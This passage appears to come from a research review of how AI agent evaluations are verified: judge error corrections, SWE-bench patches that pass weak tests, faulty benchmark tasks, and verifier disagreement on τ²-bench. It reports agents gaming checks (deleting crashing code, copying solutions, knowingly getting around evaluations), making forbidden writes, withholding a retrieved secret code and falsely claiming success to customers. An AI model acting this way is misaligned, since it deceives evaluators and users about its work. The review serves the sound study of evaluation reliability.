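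The audit found no missed violations in 50 unflagged runs, so the correction divides every model's score by 0.905 and could not have changed the models' ranking. But the true rate of missed violations could still be about 7%, which would mean about 60 across the 882 unflagged runs.

The same formula can correct an audit of a benchmark. BIRD tests whether models can turn questions into database queries, and a program compares the results of each query with those of a reference query. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for faulty reference queries, mainly by comparing them with queries from four models. The software flagged 42.8% of BIRD's 1,534 reference queries. People checked a random sample of 200 and found 68 to be wrong. Judging by the published rates, the software had flagged 62 of those 68 (91.2%) and 15 of the 132 correct ones (11.4%). The corrected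 error rate is (42.8 − 11.4)/(91.2 − 11.4), or about 39%, with an interval from 33% to 45%.

Simply counting errors in the sample gives 34%, with an interval of about the same width. The corrected figure is higher because the software flagged 42.8% of the whole benchmark but only 38.5% of the sample, which suggests the sample happened to contain fewer errors than average.

The correction also makes BIRD's later revision look less successful. In the version the maintainers released in November 2025, the share of flagged queries fell by 5.6 points, to 37.2%. Zhou and colleagues reassessed the 200 tasks for that version and found that the corrected error rate fell by only two points, to 37%, a drop well within the uncertainty.

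### Error rates may not carry over

The main objection is that an error rate measured on one agent may be wrong for another. Even a judge that isn't told which agent it is grading reads the agents' traces, which can differ in length and in the kinds of mistakes they contain. Suppose the weaker agent's mistakes are harder to spot, so the verifier rejects 80% of them instead of 90%. It then accepts 27% of the agent's outputs, and the correction, which still uses the 90% figure, gives (0.27 − 0.10)/0.80 = 21%, about twice the true success rate of 10%.

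Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the general formula. If $s$ and $f$ are the rates used in the correction, and $s_a$ and $f_a$ are the verifier's actual rates for agent $a$, the corrected success rate is off by

$$B_a = \frac{c\,(s_a - s) + (1-c)(f_a - f)}{s - f}.$$

In the example, this is (0.90 × 0.10)/0.80, or 11 points. The worse of two agents ranks higher if the bias favours it by more than the true difference between them.

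There is good evidence that error rates vary. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of the expert-labelled web runs in AgentRewardBench. One judge accepted 84% of successful runs in the shortest third but 18% in the group of long runs, which included those that hit a limit. Two other judges' acceptance rates fell from about 88% to 36% and 48%. Correcting each agent's success rate with error rates from the other agents gave results that ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low. Length may not be the cause, because long runs may also come from harder tasks. Whatever the cause, the correction fails if agents differ in how long their successful runs are.

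ScopeBench provides another example. Before the audit, Caldwell and colleagues had tested their judge on 100 earlier runs labelled by five people, and it wrongly flagged 9 of the 26 clean ones, or 35%. For six of the eight models, the judge flagged less than 35% of the runs it read, so a correction based on this rate would have wrongly implied that none of those runs broke the rules. In six of the Opus runs, for example, the trace shows that the agent retrieved the secret code and then didn't report it. The earlier test and the audit used different labelling methods, and the annotators had also disagreed about eight of the nine wrongly flagged runs, but an evaluator with only the earlier labels would not have known that the rate was wrong.

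Sharing a judge's error rates across models can also put the wrong model ahead with high apparent confidence. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. One judge had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3, and another had 0.53 and 0.18. In one comparison, the shared correction favored the wrong model, with an interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction. This is sensible, but it requires labels for each model, so sharing then saves much less labeling.

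Ameur and colleagues also simulated an evaluation of four agents. They gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates, so any remaining bias came from differences between the agents. In 250 trials, the correction never recovered the full ranking. It was off by as much as 24.5 points, and its intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time. They chose how much the agents would differ, so the simulation shows that the correction can fail this badly but doesn't measure how often that would happen in real evaluations.

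### Labelling the agent's own runs

The natural response is to label a random sample of runs from the agent being measured. In the same simulation, estimates that combined the judge's verdicts with such labels were biased by less than 0.3 points, and their intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

With a random sample, the evaluator no longer needs to know the verifier's error rates. A method called *prediction-powered inference* starts with the success rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it if the sample looks unusual:

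$$\text{estimate} = \text{share correct in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{acceptance rate overall} - \text{acceptance rate in sample}).$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how much the verdicts count. When it is 0, the estimate comes from the human audit alone. For BIRD, where the software flags errors instead of accepting outputs, setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives 34 + (42.8 − 38.5), or about 38%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large random samples this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

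With this method, labels collected for one agent are harder to reuse for another. In a sample of the weaker agent's outputs, the verifier's acceptance rate would be about 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from the stronger agent's 58% acceptance rate gives 50%, but its true success rate is 60%. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when agents have different success rates, provided the verifier's error rates stay the same.

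An evaluator could instead measure separate error rates for each type of run, but this needs many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 types, defined by length, kind of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labels from other agents, only 21% of the target agent's runs belonged to types with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the target agent's own runs reduced it to about 2 points. They don't report how many labels that 12% represents, so it's unclear which approach needs fewer labels.

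The sample doesn't have to be uniform. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having a judge rate every output and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of output on which the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. The estimate must then weight each human label by the inverse of its probability of being sampled.

A random sample doesn't protect against errors in the labels. If people accept 5% of wrong outputs and make no other mistakes, the weaker agent will appear to succeed 14.5% of the time instead of 10%, however many outputs they label. For BIRD, two annotators initially disagreed on about 14% of the tasks in a set of 298 that included the random sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows how to apply the same kind of correction to the human labels, but this requires another set of more trustworthy labels.

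### When a judge saves labels

If people have to label the agent's runs anyway, the judge may not be worth using. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, published in October 2026, compares two ways to spend the same human effort: labelling a random sample of outputs directly, or measuring a judge's error rates and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the judge's verdicts are free and the labels are divided in the best way, the number of direct labels that one calibration label replaces is

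$$\eta = \frac{c(1-c)(s-f)^2}{\left[c\sqrt{s(1-s)} + (1-c)\sqrt{f(1-f)}\right]^2}.$$

For the verifier in the opening example, $\eta$ is 1.7 for the stronger agent and 0.64 for the weaker one, so calibration reduces the number of labels needed for the stronger agent but increases it for the weaker one. With this verifier, calibration saves labels only for agents that are right between 17% and 83% of the time. A verifier with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both to save labels for any agent at all.

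The study had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs. Only 6 pairs saved labels on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. The best was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, with an $\eta$ of 1.45. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a judge would save labels because, like raw agreement, it can be high just because most outputs have the same label. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but about 81% of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so accepting all of them would have scored nearly as well, and $\eta$ was only 0.25. When the cost of running the judge is included, the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of seven judges saved labels on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two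 chatbot answers, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

These studies used exam questions and chatbot answers, but verifiers of agents' work vary much more. Applying the formula to figures given earlier gives an $\eta$ of more than 7 for Sauron's verdicts on individual criteria, but only about 0.55 for the Universal Verifier's verdicts on whole runs in its second test set. Sauron's result is for the share of criteria met, not the share of runs that succeed. Its verdicts are also far from free, at about $3 per run.

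The comparison is also too pessimistic about judges when the labels come from a random sample of the agent's own runs. Evaluators can then use the same labels to measure the agent directly and to find the judge's errors. With the best value of $\lambda$ and unlimited free verdicts, 100 labels would be as informative as about 270 direct labels for the stronger agent and 164 for the weaker one. The judge then helps even in the case where using labels only for calibration wasted them. But evaluators must estimate the best $\lambda$ from the same labels, and when they have only a few, the noise in that estimate can cancel the gain.

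## Whether passing the check means the work is right

Most software benchmarks have no human labels to correct their verdicts with. Instead, they count a task as solved if the agent's patch (a set of changes to a program's code) passes hidden tests. Anyone can challenge such a verdict by running the accepted patch on new inputs. Several groups did this in 2026 and judged between a fifth and almost half of accepted patches to be wrong, although their definitions of "wrong" varied. Many tests also reject correct patches.

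### How a wrong patch passes

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature, and the code from before the developers addressed it. Some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others already pass and should continue to. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median task has 50 tests of existing behaviour but only one that shows whether the bug is gone.

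The developers wrote that test to check their own patch, not to separate every correct patch from every wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two resulting weaknesses. A *coverage gap* is changed code that no test runs. A *semantic blind spot* is code that the tests run without checking the behaviour that matters. Blind spots are harder to find because a tool that lists the lines the tests ran will show nothing missing. Researchers therefore call a patch *plausible* if it passes a given set of tests, and *correct* only if it does what the task requires.

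One of the tasks is to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to the command-line program for the PostgreSQL database. The password should go into an environment variable, a named setting that one program passes to another. Environment variables must be text, so the developers' patch converts the password to text first. Many agents left out the conversion. Their patches work if the password is text, such as "secret", but fail if someone has entered it as a number. The original test used only "secret", so the faulty line ran without an error. Yu and colleagues found 25 such patches that had passed, and a new test with a non-text password rejects them.

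Even here, deciding what counts as wrong takes some judgment. Yu and colleagues' summary of the request includes nothing about numeric passwords. The developers' conversion suggests they expected some numeric passwords, but one could argue that a patch needs to handle only text.

### How often accepted patches are wrong

Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write stronger tests for all 500 tasks. It first wrote tests for lines of code connected to the developers' patch that no test had run. Then it wrote plausible variations on that patch that were meant to be wrong but still passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each variation was wrong or just different, and GPT-5 added tests to reject the wrong ones. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 patches that the 30 leading agents had written and the original tests had accepted. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%,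 which moved it from first place to fifth.

This study counts a patch as wrong if it fails a test that the developers' patch passes, so the result depends on whether the new tests are fair. The researchers inspected the tests and found that those for 53 tasks required an incidental feature of the developers' patch. The 19.78% figure includes those tasks after correction. Excluding them lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total, a more cautious estimate.

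Ma and colleagues instead looked for faults in each patch separately. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the official tests on 85.0% of the same 500 tasks. For each accepted patch, a model then tried to write a test that the patch would fail and the developers' patch would pass. After this step, only 58.2% of the tasks still had an accepted patch. The paper describes the 26.8-point difference as a share of the passing patches, but it is a share of all 500 tasks. The model found such a test for about 134 of the 425 patches that had passed, or 31.5%.

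A search aimed at one patch should find more errors than a fixed set of tests, but it may also find more differences that don't matter. In their review *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that two patches can return different results that the requirement allows, or differ on inputs it never mentions. Someone still has to decide whether each difference is an error.

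In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied patches that a small model wrote and that passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks used to train agents. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each patch without seeing the tests or the developers' solution. A patch counted as wrong only if both models called it incorrect and a script confirmed it. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the developers' version but a different output on the agent's version, which shows that the agent broke something. For instance, one patch to the data library pandas passed every test but ignored an option that users can set.

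Of 1,854 different patches, 484 (26.1%) were wrong by this rule. Both models approved only 36.6%. The other 37.3% were undetermined, including 172 patches that both models labeled incorrect but no script confirmed to be faulty. The rule also misses patches that break nothing but fix only part of the bug. But when two of the researchers checked 15 of the confirmed cases without knowing the verdicts, they judged only 10 and 12 of them incorrect. If similar ratios held for all 484, the confirmed share would be closer to 20%, though 15 patches are too few for a reliable estimate.

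The gap is wider when the original check is weaker. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 security flaws in C and C++ programs. Many earlier benchmarks checked only whether one input that used to crash the program still did. An agent can satisfy that check by removing the feature that crashes. In nDPI, a library for analysing network traffic, one agent deleted all the code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

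Shen and colleagues also ran each patched program on related crashing inputs, on harmless inputs and on the project's own tests. On harmless inputs, the output had to match that of a version with a fix the researchers had checked by hand. On average, agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but passed the full set of checks in only 45.3%. For the best agent, the figures were 97.2% and 59.2%. The output comparison seems to have been fair, since the researchers reviewed 18 of the best agent's patches that had failed only that comparison and found all 18 wrong. The gap may be smaller for ordinary flaws, because the researchers chose flaws whose cause lies away from the place where the program crashes, which makes superficial repairs more tempting.

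### Tests that reject correct patches

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also looked for the opposite error, in which a test rejects acceptable work. For each suspicious condition in a test, a model wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the developers' version only on that condition. If the test rejected the patch and the model still considered it a reasonable reading of the description, they counted the test as faulty. They found such a test in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). One task asks for a warning to users but doesn't give its wording, and the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one batch of eight attempts, all the patches added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the developers' sentence, and four others failed only because they had not.

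OpenAI has found the same fault in widely used benchmarks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a good solution that gives the function a different name fails. The 59.4% applies only to the reviewed tasks, which were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the tasks outside the review.

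OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, then audited that too and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review by engineers, five to a task, confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

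Most of the faults in broken tasks lead to the rejection of good patches: tests that require unstated details, descriptions that omit requirements, and descriptions that mislead agents. The exception is *low coverage*, where the tests check too little and incomplete fixes can pass. The agent review put low coverage at 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers chose it as the most common issue for 9.4%.

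Those figures look low beside the results of Yu and colleagues, whose tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 251 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The results differ partly because Yu and colleagues counted a task if a wrong patch from any of 30 agents had passed the original tests, while OpenAI's reviewers judged whether the tests as a whole checked too little. OpenAI's filter also drew on records of failed attempts, so it may have overlooked tasks that were too easy to pass. SWE-Bench Pro doesn't seem to have stronger tests than its predecessor. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

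The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which is higher than the share of tasks that OpenAI considers sound. The top model must therefore have passed some broken tasks, amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known the answer. In an earlier audit, OpenAI noted that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers had thought almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of Django had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required.

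### What maintainers would merge

Passing tests is also a lower standard than acceptance by a maintainer, which real projects require. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

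The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, even though all were already part of the software. METR treats 68% as the highest rate anyone could expect and divides the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

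But some of the unmerged patches worked and were rejected because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the problem or broke other code. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of these problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results may not hold for current agents.

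METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. This is compatible with the high rates of faulty tests in the other audits, which looked at whether a test could reject a correct patch, not whether it had done so. A patch that fails an unfair test may well have other faults. OpenAI had also picked tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are more likely.

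### Why the rates differ

| Study | Patches that passed the original check | Share judged unacceptable | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 by 30 agents | 19.8% | Patch fails a stronger test |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 1,854 by one small model | 26.1%, with 37.3% undetermined | Two models' labels and a script that shows damage |
| Ma and colleagues | about 425 by Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | A test written to separate the patch from the developers' version |
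| Shen and colleagues | about 1,950 by 11 agents | 45% | Patch still crashes, changes outputs or fails project tests |
| METR | 265 by five models | about half, after adjustment | Maintainer would not merge |

These figures shouldn't be averaged, and they don't show that the tests in the fourth row are twice as bad as those in the first. Wu and colleagues examined 33 studies and audits of patch correctness and decided against a pooled rate. The studies compare patches with different references. Some report a share of passing patches and others a share of tasks, and some examine a sample that already looked suspicious. A study that leaves a third of its patches undetermined can't be compared directly with one that puts every patch into one of two categories.

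The table gives all five results as shares of accepted patches, which depend on how good the agents are as well as on the tests. The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the tests' false acceptance rate. The original tests rejected 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts by the 30 agents in the first row. If all the rejected attempts were wrong, the tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong attempts, or about 36%. The same calculation gives about 64% for Ma and colleagues. Both estimates are for the same benchmark and nearly the same tests, so the difference must come from the agents and from how hard each study looked for errors.

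The crash check that Shen and colleagues examined varied even more between agents, accepting 93% of the best agent's wrong attempts but only 24% of the weakest agent's. The weakest agent's software often ended a run early, leaving no patch, and any check can reject a missing patch. The best agent nearly always stopped the crash, so the check could not detect almost all of its mistakes. Using the rate measured on the weakest agent to correct the best agent's score would therefore give a badly inflated success rate.

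### Passes that were not earned

A patch can also be correct without showing that the agent could have written it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) calls a pass *unearned* if the agent received full credit without a real solution to the intended task. This includes wrong or incomplete work that the verifier accepted, as well as answers that the agent found instead of working out. The *integrity gap* is the share of passes that are unearned.

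They use the word *violation* only when the trace shows that the agent knowingly got around the evaluation or misrepresented its work, and that this affected its grade or was meant to. An agent that submits an incomplete fix in good faith has an unearned pass if the tests accept it, but it has not committed a violation. Fixing that problem requires better tests, while fixing a violation requires closing off whatever the agent exploited.

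Luo and colleagues used model judges to classify 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with at least one violation ranged from 0% to 73% across models. They present these rates as describing particular evaluations rather than the models themselves, because the models ran under different conditions and passed different tasks. Two of the researchers also labelled runs by hand, but only 39 of them. They agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 runs, but kappa was only 0.25, and one researcher was consistently stricter than the other. The judges matched the researchers on all 31 runs where the two agreed about the full classification, but those were presumably the clearer runs.

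Stronger tests can't detect a copied solution if the solution is right. The evidence is in the trace, as it is when an agent breaks a policy but leaves the database in the expected state. A company that only wants a working patch may not care where it came from, but the source matters for a benchmark that is supposed to measure ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions.

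An agent may also reproduce a solution from memory. On an earlier security benchmark, Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches were nearly identical to those developers had published years before. For their own benchmark, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code, and the share of near-copies fell almost to zero. These results don't prove that the earlier patches came from memory, because some flaws may have only one sensible fix.

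### What stronger tests fixed and what they left

Yu and colleagues' first batch of new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised the number only to 198, while adding tests based on deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. Running more of the code therefore helped much less than checking its behaviour more carefully. In a sample of 100 newly rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

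Tests written in response to known mistakes catch fewer new ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues turned their scripts into 493 tests for 143 tasks. The tests rejected 264 of the 484 wrong patches the researchers had started with, but only 25% of the wrong patches in a sample from later training runs. About half of the later patches belonged to tasks with no new tests. To avoid rejecting good work, the researchers had kept a test only if at least one other acceptable patch passed it. If all of the model's passing patches for a task were wrong, no such patch existed, so some of the tasks that most needed better tests got no new ones.

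The same study compared the effects of the two kinds of error on training. Models trained on tasks from the audited collection, without the unfair tests, scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than models trained on the original tasks. Adding the 493 tests made no detectable difference. But the scores came from the benchmarks' own tests, which also accept wrong patches, so the scores couldn't show whether the model had started to write fewer wrong patches.

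Improving the task description is often the right fix for an unfair test. For 184 tasks, the researchers added the missing requirement to the description and left the tests unchanged. On average, the small model then solved each repaired task about two more times in eight attempts. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

Even the most thorough checks left some errors. Shen and colleagues reviewed patches that had passed every check and found that about 7% of those from two agents left part of the underlying flaw unfixed. Tests can't cover every input a program might receive, but a formal proof shows that code meets a precise specification for every input the specification allows. Ma and colleagues wrote such specifications for all 500 tasks. With them, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the official tests on about 95% of tasks, up from 85%, and requiring a proof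 as well lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points. With specifications in structured English, it passed the tests on 97.8% of tasks, but the attack with new tests reduced that to 80.0%.

The paper concludes that only formal specifications close the gap between passing tests and being correct. The comparison isn't quite fair, since one group of patches was checked by proof and the other by a search for any difference from the developers' version. The proof also covers only the specified behaviour, and it usually applies to a translation of the patch into another language, which model judges then compare with the original. The larger obstacle is that someone has to supply the specification. When the agent wrote its own, its test results were no better than without one. In a separate test of specification writing, only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit, and most of those that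 failed left out some behaviour the task required.

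## Whether different verifiers measure the same thing

Before release, a company can test a customer-service agent on a benchmark that stores the correct final database for each case. After release, nobody has recorded the correct result for each customer's case, so the company will probably have a model judge read the transcripts instead. Comparing success rates from before and after release makes sense only if the two verifiers measure the same thing. In November 2026 Im, whose τ²-bench study is cited earlier, tested this by scoring the same 2,160 runs in four ways. The benchmark's check and the judge gave different verdicts on almost half of the runs.

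### Four ways to score a run

The runs cover 50 airline cases and 40 retail cases, and the agents were GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Four verifiers scored every run:

- *Final-state scoring*, the benchmark's own check, compares the database and the required actions with an answer key.
- The *judge*, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls. It sees neither the answer key nor the airline's or shop's policy.
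- The *judge with the policy* is the same model with the same prompt, plus the full policy document.
- The *write rule* asks whether the case called for a change to the database (a *write*) and whether one occurred. It takes the first fact from the answer key and the second from the trace, and it ignores what the write contained.

The verifiers differ on the forbidden cancellation described earlier, which final-state scoring rejected and the judge accepted. The write rule also rejects it, for the more specific reason that a write occurred in a case that called for none. Even with the policy document, the judge accepted all 11 of the writes that people later confirmed were forbidden.

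### Consistent verdicts can be wrong

The judge read every run twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched final-state scoring on only 56.2% of runs. A verifier is *consistent* if it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same evidence, and *valid* if it measures what its users think it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low is consistent but not valid. Repeating the judge's calls tests only consistency, so the 98.2% doesn't show whether the verdicts were right.

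The judge's consistency is a little less impressive than it looks, because the published counts imply that it accepted 95.6% of all runs. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with that acceptance rate would match about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.8 between the judge's two calls, which is still high. It is about 0.07 between the judge and final-state scoring, which is barely better than chance.

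When final-state scoring and the judge disagreed, it was nearly always the judge that accepted the run. The judge accepted 929 of the 1,007 runs that final-state scoring rejected, and rejected only 17 that final-state scoring accepted. The write rule agreed with final-state scoring on 76.1% of runs and with the judge on 78.2%, so it doesn't simply reproduce the verdicts of either.

### Error rates against human labels

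To find out which verdicts were right, Im compared them with the human labels described earlier, which cover the task, the policy and the decision to change data in 120 runs. The annotators had not seen any verifier's verdict.

The first question is whether the agent handled the task correctly. The table shows the error rates on this question for the four verifiers and for GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger reasoning model that judged only the 120 labelled runs. Each rate is the published error figure divided by the share of runs that people judged wrong (43.2%) or correct (56.8%), as in the earlier calculation for the judge.

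| Verifier | Wrong runs accepted | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state scoring | 16% | 20% |
| Write rule | 50% | 3% |
| Judge | 92% | 3% |
| Judge with the policy | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0% | 74% |

The judge accepted 97% of correct runs and 92% of wrong ones. By the odds rule, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a run is correct by only about 1.05, compared with about 5 for final-state scoring. It agreed with the human labels on 58% of runs, and a program that accepted every run would have agreed on 57%.

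Final-state scoring is clearly the best of the four on this question, but it rejected about a fifth of the runs that people considered correct. Errors in the answer key may explain some of these rejections. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench reports faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since corrected some tasks, according to its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement. It is unclear whether this study used a version with those corrections. Any remaining errors would also affect the write rule, which takes half its information from the same key.

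The labels have weaknesses too. The annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company, so one could have influenced the other when they met to settle their differences. But the main results held when the analysis used only labels they had agreed on independently, and the gap between 16% and 92% is too large for a few doubtful labels to explain.

### How many forbidden writes get through

The annotators confirmed 11 runs in which the agent made a write it should have withheld, and the judge accepted all 11.

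Missing information doesn't seem to explain the judge's errors. It had originally received only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and long transcripts had their middle removed. With complete transcripts it still accepted 10 of the 11, and with the policy as well it accepted all 11. The larger GPT-4.1 accepted 9 without the policy and 10 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol did better but still accepted 6.

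Final-state scoring and the write rule caught all 11 forbidden writes. For the write rule, this is nearly true by definition, because a run counted as a forbidden write only if the answer key expected no write and one occurred. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which people considered the decision about changing data wrong for any reason. Of these, final-state scoring caught 40, Sol 34, the write rule 24 and the original judge 8. In most of the runs that the write rule missed, a write was due and did occur, but its content or timing was wrong. For example, the rule accepts a move to the wrong flight if a move to another flight was due.

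Eleven runs is also a very small sample. If the runs were independent, Sol's 6 out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 83%. Some runs may repeat the same case, which would widen that range.

Im recommends running the write rule on deployed agents, since it needs no model calls and catches the errors that judges miss most. Developers would replace the answer key by specifying, for each type of request, whether a write should occur. This seems hard to do correctly, because a request to cancel a reservation calls for a write only if the fare allows cancellation. One label for all cancellation requests would therefore be wrong for many customers. A person or program would first have to apply the policy to each reservation, which is most of the work the verifier was supposed to do.

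Sol, the stronger judge, changed its verdicts greatly when given the policy. It then caught all 11 forbidden writes and 51 of the 53 wrong decisions, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 runs that people had marked correct on all three questions. The same policy hardly changed the weaker judge's verdicts.

Sol may have enforced rules that the annotators, who looked mainly at results, did not. The airline and retail policies allow only one tool call at a time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of the airline turns with tool calls, and in 20.6% of the retail ones. A judge that applied this rule literally would reject many runs that ended well. A similar disagreement appeared in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, where four judges read τ-bench conversations along with the policy. Final-state scoring put one agent nine points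 ahead of the other, but one judge reversed the order because it penalised a procedural habit that doesn't affect the benchmark's reward.

### Policy compliance is hard to measure at all

None of the four verifiers matched the human labels on whether agents had followed the policy more often than a rule that always answers "compliant". The rule matched the labels 69% of the time, the verifiers 60% to 67%, and Sol with the policy 46%.

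This could mean that the verifiers are bad at judging compliance, or that the labels are too noisy to identify a good one. The annotators' kappa on this question was only 0.31, even after they had clarified the criterion. With so little agreement, even a good verifier can hardly score better than one that always says yes. Im therefore makes no claim about which verifier is best on this question.

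The clarified criterion was also lenient, because it counted a run as compliant if the final state complied, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. Other researchers count every broken rule, and their results vary widely. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabelled runs from τ³-bench, the successor of τ²-bench, and found at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* checked 1,368 retail runs for only two rules. It found 32 look-ups made before the agent had identified the customer, all for general product information, and three address changes made later than the required order allowed. All three runs with a late address change received full credit.

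Im's proposed remedy is to split the policy into clauses and turn each into a test of particular events in the trace. *LEANGUARD* (2026) does this for the airline, retail and telecom policies, with 45 rules written in the formal language Lean, and scores compliance separately from task completion. But the rules cover only what a program can enforce on tool calls, and two are stricter than the policy they came from. People or model judges would still have to decide the questions that need interpretation, though the evaluator would know which questions those were.

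### Two other kinds of hidden failure

Im cites two other studies of τ²-bench as support. Both are relevant, but they measure different failures.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looked for runs that ended in the correct state although the agent had skipped a required check. Suppose a customer says they booked this morning and asks to cancel under the airline's 24-hour rule, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. The final database is correct if the customer told the truth, but the same behaviour produces a forbidden cancellation if the customer lied.

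To find such runs, the researchers used programs that encode the policy's conditions for each write. They replayed each write through its program, noted what information the program had to look up, and searched the earlier trace for a call that had supplied it. If there was none, the write was a near-miss. Six agents each made 200 runs on a corrected version of the airline cases. Near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs that contained a write, or 4% to 8.5% of all runs. Im describes the higher range as a share of state-changing calls, but it is a share of runs.

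This measurement also depends on the verifier. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7% of them. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 identified the same runs. A program written by GPT-5.1-Codex reported 17% for one agent and 20% for the other, because it often failed to find look-ups that were in the trace. Agents most often skipped checking the flight's status, a check for which the researchers had added a tool, so the rate on the unmodified benchmark might be different.

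*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies failed runs in which the agent claims success. For example, an agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. Among 9,876 public runs by eight families of models, such runs made up almost half of the failures in airline and retail cases. In telecom cases, where the simulated customer can check the result, they made up only 3%.

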